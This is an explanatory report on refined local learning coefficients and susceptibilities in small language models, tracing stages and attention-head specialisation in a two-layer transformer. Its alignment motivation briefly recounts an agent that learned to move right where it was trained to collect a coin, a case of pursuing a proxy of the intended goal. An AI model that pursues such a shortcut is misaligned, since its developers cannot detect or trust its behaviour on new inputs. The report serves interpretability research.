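# Refined local learning coefficients and susceptibilities in small language models

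## What do these studies measure, and in which models?

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory describes statistical models in which many different parameter settings produce the same predictions, such as neural networks. Since 2023, researchers at Timaeus, the University of Melbourne and elsewhere have used the theory to develop measurements of trained networks, including language models. Two of these measurements apply to a single part of a model. The refined local learning coefficient estimates how tightly the loss (the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the correct next piece of text) constrains that part. The susceptibility estimates how the part responds to a slight shift in the mix of training text.

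The practical question behind both is whether people can change the training data so that a chosen mechanism forms, or fails to form, inside a model. At present they mostly cannot. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that people specify how models learn but not what they learn. Elliott and Murfet (2026), in *Susceptibilities and Patterning*, treat controlling what forms as an inverse problem, in which one chooses a structural change in the model and solves for the change in the data that would produce it. Researchers call this patterning and have tried it on a small transformer by reweighting its training text.

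### Why the data matters

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want, depends on understanding how training data shapes a model's internal structure and how that structure determines the way the model generalises. Usually, many weight settings reach the same low loss on a training set while computing their outputs in different ways, and the differences show up only on new kinds of input. In a standard example, described by Levine (2026) in *Math for AI Safety*, developers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to move right instead, which developers could not detect until the coin was moved. Most alignment techniques, including fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning from human feedback,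 act by changing the data distribution that the model effectively trains on. Developers therefore influence behaviour only indirectly, through the effect of data on structure and of structure on generalisation. They understand both steps poorly, and tests on familiar inputs cannot make up for that.

Studies of small systems give reasonable support for the link from data to structure. For example, deep linear networks learn the strongest correlations in their data first, and small language models learn common pairs of tokens before longer patterns. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues state the link from structure to generalisation more as a position than as a result.

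They also discuss two objections. The first is that trial and error may be enough, since machine learning has come this far with very little theory. They reply that engineers built steam engines by tinkering until higher pressures began to kill people and thermodynamics became necessary. The comparison makes it plausible that some theory will be needed, but it isn't evidence that singular learning theory is the right one. The second objection is that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach, which they concede is possible. A measurement that correctly predicts how a change in the data affects a model would be a better reply to both objections.

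### The test model

Much of the evidence comes from one small transformer design. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its vocabulary of 5,000 tokens is a cut-down version of the roughly 50,000 in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The model takes in up to 1,024 tokens and, at each position, outputs a probability for every possible next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is smaller when the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next. The loss would be log 5,000, or about 8.5, for a model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary, and 0.69 for one that always gave the correct token a probability of one half.

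The model has two layers with eight attention heads in each. It has no MLP layers, the blocks in an ordinary transformer that process each position separately. Hoogland and colleagues left them out so they could compare their results with the mechanisms earlier researchers had found in attention-only models. The model has 3,355,016 weights and a one-layer version has 3,091,336, so the second layer adds 263,680. That is about 33,000 per head, or around one per cent of the model. Most of the weights outside the heads convert tokens into vectors and vectors back into token probabilities.

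Training ran for 50,000 steps of 100 sequences each. It made a single pass over about 5 billion tokens from a filtered subset of the Pile, a large public collection of text that includes computer code and legal documents. The team saved a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, every 10 steps, for a total of 5,000. The run took about six hours on one GPU.

Such a model is useful only for research. Researchers study it because they can use other methods to work out what many of its heads do, then compare a new measurement with those results.

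### Attention heads and the induction circuit

The model has a vector for each position in the text. The vector begins as a representation of the token at that position, and each layer adds to it. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. At each position, a head computes a "query" from the vector there and compares it with "keys" computed from the vectors at that position and all earlier ones. Better matches get larger weights, and the head adds information from each of these positions to the current vector in proportion to its weight. The head "attends to" the positions with large weights.

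Take the text "Zorin Vale opened the door. Zorin", and suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. Nothing in general English makes "Vale" a likely word after "Zorin", yet the earlier sentence makes it the obvious guess. Two heads working in sequence can produce that guess:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one just before it. At "Vale" it adds the information that the preceding token was "Zorin".
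2. An induction head in the second layer operates at the second "Zorin". Its query matches the key at "Vale", because that key now carries the information "preceded by Zorin". The head copies "Vale" forward and so raises its probability as the next token.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this kind of hand-over is called K-composition because the later head uses the earlier head's output in its keys. The induction heads and the previous-token heads that feed them form the induction circuit. Induction differs from memorising common phrases because the same two steps work for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. To separate the two, *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts a repeated pair as an induction pattern only if the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

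Induction heads have received much attention because of when they appear. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that they develop at the same point in training as a sudden improvement in in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. The evidence that the heads cause this improvement was strong for small attention-only models but correlational for larger models with MLP layers.

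Heads are labelled layer:head, with both numbers starting from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) identify a circuit of four heads among the test model's sixteen. It consists of two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, and two previous-token heads, 0:1 and 0:4.

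### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient, or LLC, is a number that belongs to one particular setting of the weights. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it by how plentiful the nearby settings are that do almost as well. Take a setting w* at a local minimum of the loss and draw a small ball around it. Now allow the loss to rise by up to some small amount ε above its value at w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the settings in the ball that stay within that allowance. As ε shrinks towards zero, so does the volume, and it does so roughly as a power of ε:

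V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

The exponent λ is the LLC, and c is a constant. (In some cases the volume also contains a power of log(1/ε), which does not affect λ.) Halving the allowed loss leaves a fraction 2^(−λ) of the volume, so it takes λ more bits to specify the weights to the tighter tolerance.

Two toy losses with two weights, u and v, and a minimum at the origin show how this works.

For the loss u² + v², the settings of u and v with loss below ε fill a disc of radius √ε and area πε. The area is proportional to ε¹, so the LLC is 1. Halving the allowed loss from 0.01 to 0.005 halves the area from 0.031 to 0.016.

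When the loss is (u + v)², it depends only on the sum of the weights, so raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The settings with loss below ε form a strip along the line u + v = 0. Inside a ball of radius 1, the strip's area is about 2√(2ε). This is proportional to ε to the power 1/2, so the LLC is 1/2. Halving ε from 0.01 to 0.005 reduces the area from about 0.28 to 0.20, a drop of only 29%.

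The second answer also follows from a change of coordinates. If s = u + v and t = u − v, the loss is s² and does not depend on t. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables does not change the LLC, so it can be computed in either set of coordinates.

Hoogland and colleagues show how to calculate the LLC for simple losses of this sort. Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds 1/2, each direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and an unused direction adds nothing. If the loss of the test model were quadratic in every one of its 3,355,016 weights, its LLC would be half that number, or 1,677,508. This is the maximum, and real networks fall below it because many combinations of their weights are redundant, as u − v is above.

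In its exact definition, the LLC depends only on how fast the region with loss below ε shrinks as ε approaches zero, and Hoogland and colleagues warn against picturing a low LLC as a wide valley. For example, the valley of the loss 100u² + v² is much narrower than that of u² + v² and has a tenth of the area at any given ε. But halving ε halves the area in both cases, so both have an LLC of 1. Estimates on real networks use tolerances well above zero, where steepness can affect the result, and separate evidence is needed to show how far they reflect mechanisms or just curvature.

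### Estimating it on a real network

Nobody can measure volumes directly in three million dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move to a typical nearby setting. "Typical" refers to the local posterior, a probability distribution over weights w that favours low loss and closeness to w*:

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ · L_n(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖² )

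Here L_n(w) is the loss on n training examples, and β and γ are settings that the researcher chooses. The estimate of the LLC is then

λ̂ = nβ × [ average of L_n(w) over the local posterior − L_n(w*) ]

The formula gives the right answers on the toy losses. If we ignore γ, the local posterior for u² + v² is a bell curve in which each weight has variance 1/(2nβ). The average loss is therefore 1/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives 1. The same calculation for (u + v)² gives 1/2, because only the sum u + v affects the loss.

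The number β is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. Raising the temperature (lowering β) spreads the distribution away from the minimum into settings with higher loss. The value recommended on theoretical grounds is β = 1/log n.

The localisation strength, γ, acts like a spring that pulls the weights back towards w*. Without it, the distribution could drift indefinitely along unused directions and end up describing a different solution. But γ also lowers the estimate. For the first toy loss, u² + v², the estimate is 2nβ/(2nβ + γ), which is close to 1 when γ is small compared with nβ. When γ equals 2nβ, the estimate is 1/2, which is the correct answer to the other example. A large γ can therefore make a constrained direction look partly unused, so estimates are comparable only when researchers hold these settings fixed.

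Researchers sample from the local posterior using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Starting at w*, SGLD repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of text, takes a short step downhill, adds a small pull back towards w*, and adds random noise to every weight. This would be ordinary training without the pull and the noise, which keep the weights moving around w*. Over time, the weight settings visited approximate the local posterior, and the estimate comes from their average loss.

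For the test model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 separate chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with 100 sequences per batch. They set the multiplier nβ to about 22, using the formula m/log m, where m is the batch size. Theory recommends a lower temperature, with nβ equal to n/log n, or about 324,000 for five million training sequences. That value would have required tiny steps and much longer chains. Even with the smaller multiplier, estimating the LLC across training took about 200 GPU hours, more than thirty times as long as training the model.

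If the sampler's steps are too large, the estimates diverge, and if they are too small, a chain ends before its estimate has settled. If the spring is too weak, a chain can escape to a region of lower loss, which makes the measured "rise" too small or even negative. *From Global to Local* (2025) evaluates samplers by whether they recover the correct exponent, and Lau and colleagues report accurate results on deep linear networks, where theory gives the exact value. Theory gives no such value for a transformer, and most checkpoints are not at a minimum, so Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of the estimates more than their size.

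An LLC for the whole model is also coarse, since it lumps every mechanism together. Wang and colleagues introduced refined versions that let only one component vary, such as the roughly 33,000 weights of a single head, measure the loss on a different kind of text, or do both.

### What the coefficient has to do with learning

The reason to expect that this exponent matters for what a network learns comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner does not settle on one weight setting. It spreads probability over all of them and updates that probability as data arrives. The probability that ends up in the neighbourhood of a solution w* depends on a quantity called the free energy, for which Watanabe proved an approximate formula:

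F_n ≈ n · L_n(w*) + λ · log n

Lower free energy means higher probability. The formula has one term for accuracy, which grows in proportion to the number of examples n, and one for complexity, which grows only in proportion to log n.

When two solutions have equal loss, their accuracy terms cancel, and the one with the lower LLC is favored by a margin of (λ₂ − λ₁) · log n. Ignoring constant factors, the odds in its favor are n raised to the power λ₂ − λ₁. With LLCs of 1/2 and 1 and 10,000 examples, the odds are about 100 to 1 for the less constrained solution, and they increase with more data. Levine describes this as the theory's version of the old idea that learning favors simple solutions, where "simple" means having a small λ and has little to do with the number of weights.

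When the losses differ, a simpler solution with slightly higher loss can dominate until there is enough data. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues calculate that the more accurate solution takes over once n/log n exceeds the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss, where n is the number of training examples. If the more accurate solution has a loss lower by 0.001 and an LLC higher by 10, it takes over at about 117,000 examples. They consider this a danger for alignment because a simpler shortcut may dominate when there is too little data, even if the dataset specifies the intended behaviour perfectly, in the sense that this behaviour has the lowest possible loss.

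All of this is exact only for Bayesian learning. Developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the weights, and Levine notes that whether the same geometry governs that path is an open problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite some encouraging evidence from a study by Carroll and others of small transformers that learn to solve regression problems from examples in their input. Training first approached a general solution with a lower estimated LLC, then moved to a memorising solution with a higher one, as one would expect from the formula if training steps played the role of examples. But Hoogland and colleagues found periods of training in which the LLC fell, and the simple account of a learner trading simplicity for accuracy does not explain them.

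The training data also enters the formula, because both the loss and the LLC of a solution depend on the data distribution. Changing the text can therefore change which solutions are favored. A susceptibility measures this dependence on the data for one component of the model and one kind of text.

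## What stages does a small transformer pass through when trained on natural text?

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of the whole two-layer model at checkpoints throughout training and used the resulting curve to divide the run into five stages, LM1 to LM5. They then used separate measurements of the model's predictions and attention heads to work out what the model had learned in each stage.

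### Finding the boundaries

A boundary between stages is a plateau, where the LLC briefly stops changing. If training resembles Bayesian learning, the model has settled on one solution during a plateau and moves to the next when the LLC rises or falls again. Earlier work on small autoencoders (networks that learn to compress and reconstruct their input) gave this some support, as the estimated LLC jumped when the network switched to a different way of encoding its input.

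To find the plateaus, the team fitted a smooth curve to the estimates and calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They used the logarithm because the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. They placed a boundary wherever the slope was zero or dipped close enough to zero.

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | Main change identified |
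|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Bigrams |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Longer common sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | None found |

More than half of the total fall in loss came in the first 900 steps, less than 2% of training. The LLC is estimated here by multiplying the average rise in loss at nearby parameter settings by about 22, so the fall of 1.57 in LM3 means that this average rise shrank by about 0.07.

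### Bigrams and longer sequences

In LM1 the model learned bigrams, or which token tends to follow which. Its predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies in the training data at around step 900, when the cross-entropy between the two, measured at 5,000 positions, was only 0.3 above the lowest possible value. By then the model had become better at completing words such as "te/ll" and "des/ire", where the slash marks the break between tokens.

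A bigram prediction needs only the current token. To use longer sequences, the model also needs the order of the tokens, which it gets from its positional embedding, a learned vector for each position in the text. Until about step 900, setting these vectors to zero barely changed the loss at any position tested, but after that it clearly increased the loss. This is good evidence that the model changed at the first boundary, because it comes from an intervention on the model and does not depend on the LLC.

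During LM2 the model learned common sequences of three and four tokens. For each length, the team took 1,000 common sequences and compared the loss on their final token with the average loss at the same position in ordinary text. The loss fell much more on the common sequences, so the model was not just getting better at using context.

The team took these sequences from GPT-2's vocabulary, choosing single tokens that the tested model's smaller vocabulary splits into pieces. The test therefore mostly measures whether the model can complete common words and parts of words. In a sample text, the improvements included "L/in/ux" and "h/on/or/able". *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) describes LM2 more broadly as the stage in which the model learns multigrams, common sequences that may have gaps between their tokens. Hoogland and colleagues' score covers only sequences without gaps.

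### The induction circuit

The label for LM3 is based on a test of previous-token attention, which measured how much attention each head paid from the last token to the one before it in 10,000 sequences of random tokens. Using random tokens prevents a head from scoring well by responding to familiar phrases. During LM3, the score rose for the two first-layer heads that would later form part of the induction circuit. But LM3 covers only part of the growth in previous-token attention, since some first-layer heads had already begun to attend more to the previous token in LM2, and the two heads' scores continued to rise in LM4.

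For LM4, the team used random sequences in which one token appeared twice, and measured how strongly each head attended from the later occurrence to the earlier one. This score rose during LM4 for heads 1:6 and 1:7, the two induction heads. Over the same period, the model's in-context learning score dropped. This score is the loss at the 500th token of a text minus the loss at the 50th, so a lower score means the model benefits more from the extra context. The team also compared the model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel at steps 6,500 and 17,000, and found that the name "D/urs/ley" had become easier to predict after its first appearance.

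The induction circuit started forming near the start of LM2, when the key weights of the future induction heads began to overlap with the outputs of first-layer heads, as K-composition requires. This was thousands of steps before the induction heads showed their characteristic attention pattern. The circuit starts to work in LM4, but its formation also takes up most of LM2 and LM3.

The common description of LM5 as convergence may be misleading, because the stage takes up two thirds of training and the loss falls by almost as much as it does in LM4. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the model to match this improvement, so the model was evidently learning something that their tests did not cover. *Embryology of a Language Model* still lists the stage's main developments as undetermined. Hoogland and colleagues expect only large changes to produce plateaus in a curve for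 the whole model, which is one reason to compute separate curves for individual heads.

### What the LLC adds to the loss

The loss is an average over all tokens, so a new skill that helps with only a few of them may barely affect it. Barez and colleagues explain that a model can acquire many skills abruptly and still have a smooth loss curve, because the skills are useful at different frequencies and arrive at different times. In the 2022 work on induction heads, their formation appeared only as a small bump in the overall loss. The post *stagewise development in neural networks*, by the researchers behind the test model, also states that stages are often invisible in the loss.

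The LLC can reveal changes that are not visible in the loss. For example, the loss fell in both LM2 and LM3, but the LLC rose in LM2 and fell in LM3. Researchers usually take a rising LLC as a sign that the model is becoming more complex, and a falling one as a sign that it is becoming simpler.

This interpretation fits most of the run, in which the model reduced its loss by adding structure. LM3 is harder to explain because the loss and the LLC both fell. A solution with a lower loss and a lower LLC has lower free energy whatever the amount of data, so an ideal Bayesian learner would not have favoured the earlier solution. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be involved, but they do not identify the cause.

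In the same study, a small transformer trained on synthetic linear regression problems also went through five stages, and the LLC fell in two of them. Statistics based on the curvature of the loss showed only one of the boundaries between these stages.

### Sharp transitions or a gradual process?

Hoogland and colleagues trained the language model five times with different random seeds and found similar stages, so the stages are unlikely to be an accident of one run. However, they used fewer sampling chains for the four additional runs, and their detailed interpretation of the stages is specific to the main run.

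The exact boundaries depend on the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether time is on a logarithmic scale, and how close to zero a slope must be to count as a plateau. The LLC peaks at step 6,500 and reaches a low point at step 8,500, so its slope passes through zero at both steps on either time scale, but the dip between them is small enough that heavier smoothing might remove it. At steps 900 and 17,000, the LLC is rising both before and after, and its slope may only come near zero. A stricter threshold could therefore merge LM1 with LM2, or LM4 with LM5, though the boundary at step 900 has some of the best independent evidence.

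The sampling also adds some uncertainty. Most checkpoints are not at a minimum of the loss. A strong enough pull towards the checkpoint still keeps the estimates stable, but there is no theory of what they then measure. The team also reused the same random noise at every checkpoint, which makes the curve smoother than independent estimates would be.

A one-layer version of the model also matched bigram frequencies best at step 900, when it began to use its positional embedding and to improve on longer sequences. But its LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, whereas the two-layer model's LLC rose throughout LM1. Step 900 was also the one-layer model's second stage boundary, not its first as in the two-layer model. The same change in behaviour can evidently follow either a rise or a fall in the estimated LLC. The team did not investigate why the estimates moved in opposite directions, and they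 used different sampler settings for the two models, so the difference may come partly from the measurement.

The small vocabulary may also make the stages look more distinct than they would in an ordinary language model. With only 5,000 tokens, each common bigram occurs more often than it would with 50,000. Hoogland and colleagues think this may have made the plateau at the end of LM1 more prominent.

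Even in this model, the transitions are not very sudden. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, as long as all the training before it. A simpler explanation for the order of events is that some skills depend on others. For example, handling longer sequences depends on position, and induction heads depend on previous-token heads. Each skill would then improve slowly at first, speed up once its prerequisites were in place, and level off, without the model moving from one distinct solution to another. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually became more like induction heads, and together they produced a sharp change in the model's behaviour.

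The tests used for LM1 to LM4 all measure continuous quantities, such as loss and attention. This weakens the objection that the choice of metric often produces abrupt changes, as when a pass-or-fail test jumps while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. The stages look like a reasonable but approximate division of a process whose parts overlap, and Hoogland and colleagues also call them approximate.

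Researchers can use the LLC to detect a change without knowing in advance what to look for. So far, though, they have mostly matched its plateaus to mechanisms they already knew about. Barez and colleagues point out that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

### Stages in other language models

The order of the first two stages seems quite general. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) compared simple word statistics with the predictions of 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, the predictions were closest to the overall frequency of each word. They then came to resemble the frequencies of progressively longer sequences, up to five words, the longest tested. As the match with longer sequences improved, the match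 with shorter ones declined.

The same pattern appeared in Mamba and RWKV, which do not use transformer attention heads. This suggests that it comes mainly from the task of predicting text. Larger models in Pythia, a public set of models for studying training, generally went through the phases earlier than smaller ones, but in a pair of GPT-2 models the larger one went through them later. Michaelov and colleagues also found an initial phase dominated by the frequencies of single words. The LLC curve of the two-layer test model has no separate boundary for this phase.

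The later stages vary more. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models with about a billion parameters each and found most of the final induction circuit in place within roughly 1% of training. In the small test model, LM4 runs from 17% to 34% of the way through training. The percentages differ partly because the larger models trained for much longer. They had formed their circuits by 20 to 25 billion tokens, compared with about 1.7 billion for the test model. On one web-text dataset there was also another transition 10 to 20 times later, when heads began to direct much of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. The small model's five stages include no similar transition.

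The study used only ten checkpoints per model, so it shows roughly when the circuits formed but little about how abruptly they did. This is a common problem with public models. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) retrained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, because the published checkpoints were too far apart to show induction and previous-token heads forming.

These three studies support the idea that models learn in a partly predictable order, but they tracked behaviour and attention heads and did not test whether LLC plateaus mark the changes. Other researchers have estimated the LLC in models with billions of parameters, but according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026), they had no independently identified mechanism at that scale to check their estimates against.

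## How do refined learning coefficients show attention heads specialising?

Wang and colleagues computed refined LLCs for every head in the two-layer test model, using the training run that Hoogland and colleagues had divided into stages LM1 to LM5. The curves can show which heads changed around a given step and what kind of text the change involved.

### Two refinements

To compute a weight-refined LLC, the researcher picks a component, usually a head, and freezes all other weights at their checkpoint values. A data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as code, instead of the loss on the training mix.

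Let V stand for the weights that may vary and q′ for the chosen text. Let vol(ε) be the volume of the settings of V, close to those in the checkpoint, whose loss on q′ is within ε of the checkpoint's. The refined LLC is then

λ(V, q′) = − log₂ [ vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ], in the limit as ε goes to zero

This is the same exponent as before, written in terms of halving. If V includes all the weights and q′ is the training text, the formula gives the ordinary LLC.

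To estimate the learning coefficient of one head, SGLD computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of text as usual, but updates only that head's weights and adds noise only to them. For a data-refined estimate, the batches come from the chosen text. The loss is still computed from the whole model's predictions, so the estimate for a head depends on how the rest of the model uses that head's output.

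Wang and colleagues ran four chains of 200 steps for each estimate, with the multiplier nβ set to 30 and the localisation strength γ set to 200. This γ pulls the weights fairly strongly back toward their trained values. If the loss rises as ½hx² when the weights move a distance x in some direction, that direction adds 1/4 to the estimate when h equals γ/nβ (about 6.7), and approaches its full 1/2 only when h is much larger. A head has about 33,000 weights, so its LLC could in principle be as high as 16,500, but the final estimates run from roughly 20 to 50. Some of the gap comes from real redundancy in the weights and some from the localisation, which is another reason to rely more on comparisons between heads than on the absolute values.

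Data refinement adds a complication because the definition assumes that no nearby parameter setting has a lower loss than the checkpoint. Training on a mix of text pushes the model towards a minimum of the loss on that mix, which need not be a minimum of the loss on code alone.

### Why the values of separate heads do not add up

The refined LLCs of a model's heads need not add up to the model's total LLC, so a head's refined LLC can't be read as its share of that total. For example, the toy loss (u + v)² has an LLC of 1/2 when both weights can vary. If u is frozen at zero, the loss becomes v², and the settings of v with loss below ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so the LLC of v alone is also 1/2. By symmetry, so is the LLC of u alone. The two separate LLCs add up to 1, twice the LLC of the pair.

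Each weight looks fully constrained because the other can't move to compensate. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* describes the discrepancy using mixed terms, the parts of the loss that depend on both components at once. Here (u + v)² equals u² + v² + 2uv, and the mixed term 2uv is zero whenever either weight stays at zero.

The error can also be in the opposite direction. For the loss u²v², freezing either weight at zero makes the loss zero for every value of the other weight, so each weight alone has an LLC of 0. But moving both weights away from zero raises the loss, and the LLC of the pair is 1/2.

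In the trained model, the refined LLC estimates for the sixteen heads add up to several hundred, while the estimate for all the weights together is below 200. A head's refined LLC therefore describes how tightly the loss constrains that head with all other weights fixed. The separate values don't show whether two heads can compensate for each other, or whether one can adjust to a change in the other.

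### Working out what each head does

To test whether the curves reflect the heads' functions, Wang and colleagues needed a description of each head that did not come from the LLC. They identified the previous-token and induction heads from their attention patterns, as in earlier work on this model. They called head 0:5 a current-token head because it attends almost entirely to the token at its own position.

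For the finer classification, they replaced a head's output with its average over the dataset, a procedure called mean ablation. They searched 100,000 samples of training text for the 1,000 tokens whose loss rose most as a result. A program then compared each of these cases with a series of templates, in a fixed order:

1. An induction pattern, in which the text repeats a sequence that appeared earlier.
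2. A bracket pattern, in which the next token closes something that an earlier token opened. The team used a broad definition that includes quotation marks, "neither … nor" and a question mark after "Why".
3. A phrase with a gap, such as "prevent … from".
4. A phrase without gaps.

The program assigned each case to the first template that fit, and the head received the label that covered the most cases. The team also read examples by hand, including those the program had failed to classify.

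| Type | Heads | Typical role at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 0:1, 0:4 | Supply the induction heads |
| Current-token | 0:5 | Unclear |
| Induction | 1:6, 1:7 | Continue sequences that appeared earlier in the text |
| Multigram, first layer | 0:0, 0:2, 0:3, 0:6, 0:7 | Common phrases; 0:7 also helps with brackets |
| Multigram, second layer | 1:0 to 1:5 | Common phrases, such as "years ago" (1:0); brackets and quotation marks (1:5); "neither … nor" (1:3) |

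Some of these labels are much better supported than others. The bracket template covered 98% of the cases for 1:5 but only 23% for 0:7, which the team labelled a bracket head by reading examples. The template for phrases without gaps is loose, since it matches any sequence that occurs in at least two of a head's cases. "Multigram" is partly a name for the heads left over after the team removed those with distinctive attention patterns.

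### Heads that start alike and grow apart

Early in training, the heads' curves have similar shapes. By the end, they differ in height, overall shape and the steps at which they peak. Many curves rise quickly as the head specialises and later fall.

Wang and colleagues grouped the curves automatically with K-means clustering. For each head, they joined two curves end to end, one measured on the training text and one on code from GitHub. K-means treats each joined curve as a point whose coordinates are its values at all the checkpoints, and searches for the grouping that puts every point close to the average of its group.

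K-means with three groups correctly separated the first layer's heads into the two previous-token heads, the current-token head and the five multigram heads. With two groups, it separated the second layer's two induction heads from its six multigram heads. With four groups in the second layer, it paired the two multigram heads that specialise in brackets and similar constructions, 1:3 and 1:5. It also split the other four multigram heads into two pairs, but the team found no corresponding difference between those pairs in what the heads do.

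This agreement is unlikely to be luck, since there are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight and 168 ways to divide eight heads into groups of two, one and five. But the team chose the number of groups by looking at the curves, after the standard statistical scores for choosing it had worked poorly on so few curves. Other clustering methods mostly produced the same groups, with some exceptions. For example, one method, when set to find two groups in the second layer, put the bracket heads together with the induction heads.

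The team expected the values to separate heads by complexity, because the LLC should measure complexity. They had no reason to expect the groups to match the functional types, so they observed this match in the first training run rather than predicted it.

The other training runs are a better test. Wang and colleagues trained three more models that differed only in their random seed. They assigned each model's heads to the groups found in the first run, using a version of K-means that compares the shapes of curves and ignores their height. In the second layer, with two groups, the method picked out exactly the induction heads in all three models. One model had two such heads and the others had one each. Picking the correct number of heads at random in each model would get all three right about once in 1,800 attempts.

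The results in the first layer were weaker. With three groups, the method classified every head correctly in one of the new models. In another, it grouped a multigram head with the current-token head, and in the third it did not separate the current-token head from most of the multigram heads. The curves identify induction heads reliably in this small design, but they only partly distinguish the types of head within the first layer.

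Two of the four models developed two induction heads and two previous-token heads, and the other two developed only one of each. In some of the additional runs, unlike the first, the whole-model LLC never fell, so there was no LM3 stage. The multigram heads' curves still began to fall after LM2 in every run. The fall in individual heads therefore seems to be more general, and it appears in the whole-model curve only when other changes do not cancel it out.

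### Simple rules and memorised phrases

Among the second-layer heads, the induction and bracket heads ended with lower refined LLCs than the heads that mainly complete common phrases. This fits the interpretation of the LLC as the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights when the tolerance halves.

An induction head applies the same rule to any tokens, so a change to its weights doesn't affect what it does if the matching and copying are preserved. A head that has memorised "years ago", "first-ever" and many other phrases has to connect particular tokens with particular continuations. Each new phrase constrains the weights further, leaving fewer directions in which they can move without raising the loss.

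To test this, Wang and colleagues counted the distinct phrases and bracket pairs among each multigram head's 1,000 most affected cases and compared the count with the head's final refined LLC. The count accounted for 78% of the variation in the LLC across the five first-layer heads and 81% across the six second-layer heads. These correlations are strong, but they rest on few heads. The count is also only a rough guide to how much a head has memorised in total, since it measures the variety of only its most affected cases.

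In *38.2*, an episode of a podcast on AI safety research (Filan, 2024), Jesse Hoogland, one of the researchers on the project, said that other work had found the same kind of relation in small networks trained on artificial tasks, where the LLC rose with the number of things the network had to memorise. Researchers can set the amount of memorisation in advance for those tasks, but not for a head trained on natural text.

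Wang and colleagues make the claim about simple rules only for the second layer, and there is another possible explanation for it. Changing the weights of a head that matters a lot for the loss will raise the loss quickly, whether the head does something simple or complicated. When they replaced each head's output with its output on a different, randomly chosen text, the ranking of heads by the resulting damage was very close to the ranking by refined LLC. A ranking by the total curvature of the loss was also similar. A high refined LLC could therefore mean that a head has memorised a lot, that the model relies on it heavily, or both. Phrases are so common in ordinary text that the two would often occur together.

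Ablation also takes less compute than sampling. It distinguishes most of the same types of head, though the induction head 1:6 and the current-token head stand out more clearly in the refined LLC. Ablation did better with head 0:0, which had an unusual role for much of training. At step 8,500, it spread its attention over all the spaces in the preceding text. The refined LLC grouped it with the multigram heads, and it eventually became one.

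### One induction head and computer code

Changing the text while leaving all the weights free reveals fairly little. Wang and colleagues computed the whole-model curve on short stories, Wikipedia articles, research abstracts from four fields, and text in English, French and Spanish. These curves had much the same shape as the original but were higher or lower. Among the abstracts, the LLC was highest for mathematics and lowest for economics. The fall in LM3 flattened out on several datasets and came slightly earlier on others, which the team attributed to a change in sampler settings since the original study. Only the curves for programming languages had a clearly different shape.

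The team therefore combined the two refinements and measured the coefficients of individual heads on code from GitHub. They predicted that a second-layer multigram head whose phrases are rare in code would have a lower coefficient on code than on the training text, because most of what it has memorised would be irrelevant there. They also predicted that a second-layer induction head would have a higher coefficient on code, because code constantly repeats variable names and syntax. Both predictions were correct. An overall difference in scale between the two kinds of text could not explain this result, since it would move every head's coefficient in the same direction.

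The comparison also separated the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7. Their final values were almost identical on the training text, but the value for 1:6 was considerably higher on code. If the measurement tracks function, 1:6 should matter more than 1:7 for the kind of repetition common in code. The team checked this by ablating each head and reading the passages where the loss rose most. The passages for 1:6 tended to involve punctuation and special characters, while those for 1:7 came more from ordinary language.

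This is the clearest case in the study of a refined LLC pointing to a difference that the researchers then confirmed by another method. The confirmation depends on a reading of the most extreme examples, so it shows a difference in emphasis but doesn't measure its size. The paper was also written after the experiments, so readers can't check whether the team made predictions of this kind before testing them.

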